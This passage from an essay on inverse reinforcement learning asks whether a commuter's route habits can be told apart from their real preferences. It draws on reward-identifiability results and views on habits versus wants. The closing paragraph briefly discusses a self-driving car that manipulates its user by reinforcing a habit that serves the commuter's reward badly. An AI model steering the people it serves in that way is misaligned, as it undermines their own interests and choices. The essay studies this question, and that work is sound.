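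Assuming the wrong prior can change how the recovered reward ranks policies. A wrong temperature only multiplies the differences between rewards by a constant, but a habit adds a term to them. For any habit, this term distorts the ranking for at least one real reward. Suppose a person has no preferences, so their real reward ranks all policies equally. If every state offers the same number of actions, a maximum-entropy agent with that reward chooses evenly among them. If the person has a habit, they do not choose evenly, so the recovered reward has to rank some policies above others.

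They also study a weaker requirement, that the recovered reward agree with the real one only about which policies are best. The Boltzmann model meets it exactly when the demonstrator takes every action at least some of the time and the best actions most often. In the commute, where the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models coincide, a habit is therefore harmless as long as it never makes the worse route the more common one. The 90/10 habit fails this condition because it makes the commuter take the worse route more often.

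A third version allows a small error in the reward. To keep the error within ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the departure may change the reward by at most about 2ε times the reward's size, ignoring changes that don't affect how policies rank. A 90/10 habit adds 2.2, which is minor for someone who prefers the bridge by 50 but more than twice the preference of someone who prefers it by 1. No fixed habit meets the condition, because it has to hold for every reward the person might have.

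Skalse and Abate prove that no model whose behaviour varies continuously with the reward can meet this standard for every disturbance below a given size, however small that size. A tunnel habit of only 51/49 adds 0.04 to the tunnel's apparent reward, enough to reverse a preference of 0.01 for the bridge. They note that the problem arises only for rewards close to zero and suggest excluding such rewards. Getting the preference backwards does little harm to a commuter who hardly cares which road to take. The 90/10 habit is a more serious problem because it can reverse preferences that matter.

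Their results also affect the designs that use several environments. A tiny error in the analyst's discount or transitions can cause a very large error in the recovered reward. Suppose a shaping term gives the bridge a potential of 1,000. At the right discount the term cancels along the trip, but if the discount is off by 0.01, it leaves 10, which is ten times the commuter's preference. This worst case requires a reward that contains an enormous potential, and a reward built from a few road features usually can't contain one. But it can if the analyst gives every action a separate reward, as the results of Cao and colleagues allow.

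### Whether habits are part of what a person wants

Even if the designs work and we learn that the commuter's reward is 1 higher for the bridge but their habit favors the tunnel 90/10, someone still has to decide which road the self-driving car should take.

One position is that the habit is part of what the commuter wants, since people often build routines on purpose and may be glad not to reconsider them. Habits can also be evidence about rewards. Under policy compression, the commuter takes the tunnel by default because it is the better road on most days, so a car that knows nothing about today's traffic would do well to follow the habit. Whether to keep the habit also depends on why someone wants to infer the reward. Rawat and Rust recall that Ng and Russell had two reasons for doing so, to model how people and animals learn and to build an agent that can do a task well. For the second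 purpose, copying a skilled driver's habits may be what we need.

The opposite position is that a habit is part of how people choose, not part of what they want. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in video would record the blow as a choice, and the inferred reward would include a preference for hitting people. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords. An algorithm might infer from the keystrokes that this person wants to reset passwords again and again. In both cases, almost everyone would agree that the behaviour is not something the person wants. The commuter's habit is less clear-cut, since it may come from unease as well as from the effort of planning.

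A third position is that no fact about the commuter separates their reward from their habits. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Armstrong develops the idea in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict behaviour. On this view, an assistant that predicted the commuter perfectly would still need the commuter or someone else to decide which parts of the behaviour to serve.

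Jan Kulveit argues in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that separating a person's reward from their habits may fail for a deeper reason. The argument assumes a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make those predictions come true. A goal is then a kind of prediction, such as the prediction of not being hungry, and it affects behaviour only through the same layered model of the world that holds the person's beliefs. Someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about. It would be a mistake to infer that this person wants to fail, but on this theory they have no separate set of wants to check that inference against. Kulveit adds that it may not make sense to extend a person's values to situations their model of the world doesn't cover.

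The idea that goals are a kind of prediction resembles the exchange rule, which lets a reward and a default probability substitute for each other. But in KL control the two remain different things, and we can tell them apart by changing the stakes. If goals are a kind of prediction, raising the stakes might just change the predictions.

In the comments on the essay, one reader agrees that inferring values is hard but doubts that the theory of predictive minds makes it any harder. Standard decision theory already has a version of the problem, because different combinations of beliefs and values can represent the same preferences. The reader adds that some versions of the theory can reproduce ordinary rational planning exactly, and that models of people with limited mental resources, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value, "seem easier to extract values from". Kulveit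 replies that the trade-off in decision theory is more limited, because it preserves the structure of the person's decisions, and that the predictive theory has real trouble explaining motivation. Kulveit is moderately confident in the theory, giving a 60% probability that brains choose actions as it describes.

The reader's point about limited resources holds for KL control only when we compare the same action under different conditions. Making the bridge better always makes the commuter take it more often. But the commuter prefers the bridge and still takes the tunnel on 77% of days, so the road taken more often isn't necessarily the better one. Values are therefore easier to extract from such a model if we can change the conditions or already know the default. With a single record of choices, values and the default are as hard to separate as Kulveit suggests.

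The decision also affects how to judge a car that changes the commuter's habits. After a year of rides over the bridge, the commuter may have a 90/10 habit in favour of the bridge, while after a year in the tunnel the old habit may be stronger than ever. If habits count as wants, both cars could be said to give the commuter what they want. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong use the division between reward and planner to define manipulation as a machine steering a person into situations where the person's own choices serve their reward badly. By that definition, the car that strengthens the tunnel habit comes closer to manipulation, but applying the definition requires first separating the commuter's reward from the habit.
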